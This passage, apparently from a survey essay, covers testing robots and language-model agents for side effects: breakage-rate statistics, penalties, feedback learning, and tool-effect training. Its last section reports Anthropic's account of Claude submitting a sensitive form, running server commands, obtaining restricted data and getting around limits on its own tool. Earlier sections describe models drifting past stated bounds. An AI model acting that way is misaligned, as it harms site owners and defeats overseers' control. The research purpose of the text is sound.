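| The penalty values a laptop at 1 instead of 10 | breaks the laptop | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |

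In the first row, removing the time limit is enough to save the vase, so the limit is causing the damage. In the second, only the flat agent can learn the detour, so the designer should retrain the worker. In the third, every agent breaks the laptop, and changing the hierarchy won't help until the penalty is corrected. If removing the bounds increases the damage, they were preventing some of it and should stay.

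These comparisons need many trips when damage is rare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per agent, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same kind of calculation gives about 2,300 trips per agent for telling a 1% breakage rate from a 2% one.

### What a clean record shows

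Suppose the robot makes 300 trips and breaks nothing. If its true breakage rate were 1%, the probability of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make the record even less likely, so the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For n clean trips, the exact upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

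| Clean trips | 95% upper limit on the breakage rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Gao and colleagues ran five trials per condition for each model in their first set of tests. Five is a reasonable number for comparing average success over many conditions, but it is far too few to show that damage is rare in any one of them.

A single breakage raises the number of trips needed for a 1% limit from about 300 to 473. The tester must fix the number of trips beforehand, because a robot that breaks the vase on 1% of trips has a 63% chance of at least one clean run of 300 in 20 attempts. Running several tests also makes it more likely that at least one will be clean by luck. To be 95% confident in all five limits at once, the tester needs 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 clean trips per test.

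The calculation assumes that the trips are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be, because they can share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose the agent makes 30 of the 300 trips in each of ten offices, and the layout alone determines whether the vase breaks. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%. One trip in each of 300 different layouts would be much better evidence.

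The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the tester sampled. If one trip in ten after deployment is on a wet floor and no test trip was, the test results don't rule out a breakage on every wet trip. The overall breakage rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. More test trips on dry floors would reduce only the first term. The tester needs a new count after any change to the agent, including further learning.

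### Damage that existing tests miss

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method are not ready for use outside small test environments. They present no experiments and are mainly concerned with very powerful systems, but each problem they raise suggests a test for an office robot.

The first objection to all three methods is that they need a warm-up period to learn the values behind the penalty. Values learned in a simulator may not fit the real world, and if the robot learns them in a real office, nothing prevents damage until it has done so. A tester should therefore count all damage starting with the robot's first action in the new office, including any damage it does while learning.

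They also object that the methods assume the agent observes the whole state and can predict what follows from it. They think this is least of a problem for AUP, because it needs only a learned value function. A tester could check this by hiding the vase behind a cupboard until the robot is one square away, or by setting up damage that takes several minutes to appear.

The methods also cannot distinguish a harmful large change from a necessary one. Suppose the robot is blocking a fire exit and can clear it only by knocking over the vase. If the robot stayed put, it would score perfectly on a test that counted only broken objects. A commenter on the post suggested that the agent stop and ask a person. Schimpf and Fluri liked the idea, but replied that almost every decision closes off some alternative, so the agent might ask about nearly everything. The tester should count unnecessary questions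 as well as damage.

Finally, they suspect that a second agent could disable the future-task method's protection, which a test with only one agent cannot reveal. The method pays its bonus only for goals that both the agent and an imaginary idle agent could reach. Suppose another machine would wreck the office if the parcel robot did nothing. The idle agent could then reach no goals, so the bonus would be 0 even if the real robot stopped the other machine, and the robot would have no reason to spare the vase.

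### Learning a penalty from people

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) offers two remedies when a test finds side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous. In the first, the agent collects people's judgements of its actions and learns the missing penalty from them. It trains a model to extend the judgements to situations nobody has judged, then plans again with the new penalty.

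The agent still puts the task first. It may give up only a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack, and does as little damage as it can within that limit. To find the smallest slack that avoids all damage, the designer solves the task once without restrictions and once with every harmful action forbidden, then subtracts the second reward from the first. In the parcel office this is 16 − 14 = 2. With a slack of 1, the robot would break the vase however large the penalty. In the corridor, the second problem has no solution, so no amount of slack will avoid all damage.

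Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on simulated box-pushing, where the box can dirty a rug, and on driving, where a fast car splashes pedestrians. They compared the learner with an agent that knew every side effect and with one that asked for no feedback. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and gives it a better action, needed the fewest examples but required constant supervision. Having a person approve or reject randomly chosen actions also reduced damage considerably with 500 queries. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about places the person never went. When damage was avoidable, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the task's cost.

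The method worked much less well when the agent could not observe what caused the damage. The box-pushing agent's state did not include the type of floor, so it could not learn that a rug was different from bare floor.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The robot asks most often in the kinds of situations where its earlier predictions were wrong, and it weighs the information it expects to gain against the effort the person must make. The table gives the average cost of completing three simulated tasks.

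| Task | Ignoring side effects | Learned penalty | True penalty known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a city, some damage unavoidable | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Passing vases, some damage unavoidable | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Pushing a box, damage avoidable | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

The method raised the cost by 16% in the box task, which fits Anand and Saisubramanian's conclusion that it does not substantially affect task performance, but by 75% in the vase task. The simulated feedback in these experiments was also immediate and accurate, which real people's feedback often isn't.

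Telling an agent what its actions broke may reduce harm with less loss of helpfulness than a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents working on shared code did favours for one another, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports that traced each failure to the code responsible cut the harmful share to 20.7%, while the rate of favours rose to 87%.

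### Changing the office instead

The other remedy is to change the environment instead of the agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), the agent shows a person some sample trips. The person estimates the damage and picks the change to the environment that would reduce it most, after subtracting the cost of making the change. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if the task has become too inefficient or the damage hasn't fallen.

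Moving the vase out of both rows would solve the parcel robot's problem. If breaking the vase counts as a loss of 10 and moving it as a loss of 1, moving it has a net benefit of 9, and the robot still earns 16 by the short route. Moving the vase also works in the corridor, where no feedback could have taught the robot a way round.

In the box-pushing experiment, the person could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. After at most five sample trips, the method found one that prevented all the damage without reducing task performance. Driving was harder, and in the 2022 version of that experiment Saisubramanian and colleagues had to allow the car 25% more travel cost. Trying every available change then eliminated the damage after ten sample trips, but trying just four only reduced it.

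People seem willing to help. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein analysed 180 survey responses for each of two products. About 74% of respondents would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For a self-driving car, 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes. The products were imagined, so people may do less in practice.

Reshaping the environment requires control over the building, and a permanent change may interfere with other robots or later tasks. The robot also learns nothing from the change, so if it is safe only because someone moved the vase, it will need the same help in its next office. A learned penalty can transfer with the robot if the next office has the same kinds of hazard and the robot can observe them. After either remedy, the tester has to run the whole sequence again, because a new penalty can make the robot stand still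 and a moved vase may end up on another route.

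## Language-model agents that divide work among subagents

The agents described so far learned their subtasks by collecting reward. Many newer agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a calendar or a web browser, and a lead model often splits a job among several other models, called subagents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which each agent handles a temporary subgoal derived from the overall goal, then hands its output to the next agent. The same description would fit a manager and its workers.

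Suppose a lead model has to schedule an hour-long meeting for three people on Thursday. It tells one subagent to find an hour when all three are free and another to send the invitations. If there is no free hour, the first subagent can report this or create one by deleting someone's dentist appointment. The appointment is like the vase because the request didn't mention it and the quickest way to meet the subgoal destroys it.

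### Where the likeness ends

A HIRO manager expresses its subgoal as numbers, so the worker's remaining distance can be calculated. A lead model writes its subgoal in words, which can be ambiguous. For example, "Find an hour when all three are free" doesn't specify whether lunch counts as free or whether the subagent may move an appointment. However, the lead model can add "don't change anyone's calendar" without retraining anything. A language model has also learned from its training text that people want to keep their dentist appointments, whereas the parcel robot had no such knowledge about vases.

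Because subagents are general-purpose, the risk of side effects extends beyond a single subtask. Any subagent that can edit a calendar can delete an appointment, whatever its subgoal.

These agents usually have no explicit penalty term either. A language model's caution comes from its training and instructions, so a designer who finds it careless has no penalty weight λ to raise, whether by hand or automatically after each accident. Armstrong's argument about helpers also applies, because a lead model that only writes requests changes very little directly.

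| Ingredient | Stand-in for subagents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Option | a written skill | the model may ignore it or use it in the wrong place |
| Side-effect penalty | permissions, and instructions such as "ask before deleting" | permissions cover only listed actions; instructions work only if the model follows them |
| Bounded subgoal | limits on time, steps and spending, and a description of what counts as done | the limits are easy to enforce, the description is not |

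Restricting a subagent's permissions works like putting an infinite penalty on the forbidden actions and no penalty on the rest. A subagent with read-only access to the calendar cannot change the appointment there, but if it can also send email, it could still write to the dentist and cancel.

Step limits work almost the same way for subagents and have the same main fault. Suppose cancelling an appointment carefully takes three turns (look it up, ask the owner, delete it) and doing it carelessly takes two. A two-turn limit then rules out the careful plan, just as the 8-move limit did when a cupboard lengthened the parcel robot's detour.

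A limit on spending or steps also gives an agent little indication of when its work is good enough. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term goal drift for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent may keep searching a topic after it has found the key information. A verifier may also reject answers that already meet the goal because it accepts only answers beyond doubt, which is the same fault as in Arbital's broomstick example.

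*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats budgets, delegation, appeals to a human supervisor and decisions to stop as ways of spending limited resources on a goal, and proposes satisficing as the standard for agents that work under such limits. Little research addresses how to set the thresholds. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls satisficing among several agents underexplored and points out that one agent may set a threshold based on what it believes is achievable, while the agent that must meet it faces the actual constraints. In the example, the lead model asks for a free hour without having seen the calendars.

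### Skills written as text

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can write down what it learns on some tasks and use it on others. Their method, HExA, is hierarchical in the sense that later skills build on earlier ones. It doesn't divide a job between a lead model and subagents, but a lead model could give skills like these to subagents.

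HExA has three parts. An actor has up to 25 turns to attempt a task by calling tools. A second language model, the evolver, compares successful and failed attempts and records skills and common mistakes in a skill bank. A retriever then adds the highest-rated entries to the actor's instructions for the next attempts, while the actor's parameters stay fixed.

The main tests were physics puzzles in which the actor places a red ball in a simulated scene. In the catapult puzzle, the ball must drop onto one end of a lever to fling a green ball to a target. One skill gives a recommended starting position and explains how the drop height changes the range. Another covers heights where a tiny change moves the landing point a long way. Its instructions are to try the midpoint between two failed heights, and to commit once the predicted landing is within 0.8 units of the target.

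These entries nearly fit the definition of an option. Each has a condition for when to use it, which corresponds to the initiation set, and a strategy, which corresponds to the policy. The 0.8-unit rule serves as a stopping threshold. But a written skill is advice that the actor has to interpret, whereas an option's policy determines what the worker does in each state.

On new catapult layouts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 11% of the time when it could experiment but had no skills. With skills learned on other catapult layouts, it succeeded 82.7% of the time and needed about half as many turns.

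For the transfer test, the evolver received the skill banks from three easier puzzles and a description of the catapult, but no attempts at it. It picked out the relevant skills, removed details such as coordinates, and rewrote the principles for the new objects. Success rose from 11% to 44%, a little under half the gain from skills learned on the catapult itself.

Skills from the wrong puzzle did not help the actor. On another puzzle, it succeeded 50% of the time with the right skills, 12% with no skills, and 9.3% with a similar amount of text about a different puzzle. A person or a model therefore has to judge which skills suit a new domain before the agent uses them.

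Chandra and colleagues report success, the number of turns and the amount of text used, but not side effects. Their retriever ranks skills by a reward that combines success with efficiency. If the parcel robot used this system, "go straight to the desk" would rank above "go round by the upper row", and a broken vase would not lower its rank. A list of mistakes could include "don't drive over the vase", but only if the record showed that driving over it was a mistake.

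The method also depends on trial and error in the new domain. Averaged over the two hardest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its skill bank succeeded 19% of the time without feedback, 45% with longer reasoning, and about 90% with feedback on whether each attempt had worked. A failed attempt is harmless in a simulated puzzle but may delete an appointment in a real calendar.

### Training a model on what its tools change

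*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) directly addresses the side-effect problem with EffectWorld, a simulated office where every tool has a label for its effect on the world.

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: only computes | work out the date of next Friday | don't call it for something already known |
| Read: looks but changes nothing | find events | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
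| Write: makes a change that can be corrected | move an event | read the present state first |
| Destructive: makes a change that can't be taken back | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. Each tool also has a list of what it reads and changes, and a flag for whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. A program replays the agent's calls and checks them against these labels. A task counts as a success only if the agent reached the goal, followed the rules on confirming actions, repeating calls and reading first, and changed nothing outside the goal. The last condition measures side effects, which most of the tests above did not.

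The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it to imitate about 6,000 correct solutions in the office, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They gave it the rules in words but, in the standard version, did not show it the labels.

After training, the model's success rate on office tasks rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it had made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 tasks and changed something unrelated in 10% of those tasks. An early version of the trained model broke none of the rules. On harder office tasks, with unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, success rose from 52% to 81%. The model still never asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant, and the early version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings.

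The last test used an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The same rules applied, and the irreversible actions were buying, cancelling and refunding. The table compares several kinds of training over 547 tasks.

| Training | Success | Irreversible calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Standard | 83% | 24 |
| Labels shown, and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
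| Added examples of declining when a tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| Added examples of declining when the tools offered don't fit | 74% | 64 |
| Standard, then training to prefer good actions to bad ones | 67% | 5 |

Standard training in the office made the model more capable in the shop but less careful. The untrained model usually asked before it spent money, and the trained model asked less often. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had associated the rule with the names of the office tools. The experiment measured, for side effects, the failure suggested earlier, in which a worker learns to avoid blue vases and then drives through a white one.

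Showing the labels helped only a little, and the difference in violations per task was not statistically significant. The last row has the fewest unconfirmed calls, but the model also completed fewer tasks. Two other methods, which directly lowered the probability of bad actions, reduced success in the shop by 12 and 21 points compared with further standard training.

Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls after training, rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. Before training, these models had succeeded on fewer than 15% of the shop tasks, so they probably made few unconfirmed calls partly because they did little at all. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the simulated user approved every proposal it recognised, even a wrong one. The results may not hold for the much larger models that companies use as agents.

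But larger models have related problems. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a finding by Li that frontier agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes in which the outcome of the first attempt was still uncertain or the request had arrived twice. They also describe guards that work outside the model, such as Progent, which gives each call only the privileges it needs. Such a guard doesn't depend on habits the model may lose in a new domain, but someone has to write its rules for the new tools.

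### Whether language models treat a bounded goal as bounded

A lead model can state a bound in a sentence, such as "keep the stock at about 100 units". Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to bounds like this over many steps. On each of four tasks, they ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for ten episodes of 100 steps each.

In the simplest bounded task, the model had to keep one level near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and the level also changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. After each step, it received its rewards and penalties separately, along with the full history of the episode.

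Both models largely succeeded at this task, including waiting when the level was too high. They did worse when they had to keep two independent levels near 100. In one episode, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was 227 above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, and the level finished 10,978 above the target. On the second-to-last step, the model earned 325 points by adding 325 units, while the penalty was about 110,000, so a badly chosen penalty weight can't explain this behaviour.

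In another task, the model could add up to 10 units per step, divided between two totals. Neither total had an upper bound, but each further unit brought less reward, and imbalance between the totals was penalized. From the eleventh step of one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total, which finished at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. Telling the models to balance the totals improved the results but didn't prevent all the failures.

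Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these episodes to illustrate kinds of failure and give no overall failure rates. Some episodes went well throughout. Both models are also old by late 2026, so the results show that a model can understand a bound and later stop following it, but not how often current models do so.

One possible cause is that the model starts to copy its own recent actions from the history. If so, it could help to have a lead model assign each short stretch of work to a fresh subagent. A 25-step limit would have ended the first of those episodes before the problem began, but in the second the model was already adding too much by step 10. The model always had the full history in this experiment, so the results can't show whether using fresh subagents would help.

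A later experiment tested the related ability to give up a goal when a better one is available. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose which nets to fill and could switch when the offers changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once in a run. It also completed fewer goals than people. This is evidence of excessive persistence, though not of exceeding a stated bound. A lead model needs its own way to interrupt subagents, because they may not drop a subgoal that no longer serves the task.

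### Unintended actions on real websites

Side effects of this kind have now occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways the company had not intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, ran commands on a server, obtained restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

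According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as web searches, form filling and data collection. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

The parcel robot does the same in the narrow corridor if its rule puts delivery first. A subgoal for a language model therefore needs a second way to end, in which the subagent reports that it can't do the work within its limits and the lead model accepts that report. Dietterich's usual pseudo-reward doesn't give a worker this option.

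The report is stronger evidence that such side effects happen than of how common they are, because a set of cases doesn't give a failure rate. It also covers Claude's behaviour in general, so it doesn't show whether dividing work among subagents makes them more or less likely.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on alignment training and classifiers, which are separate programs that check for unwanted behaviour.
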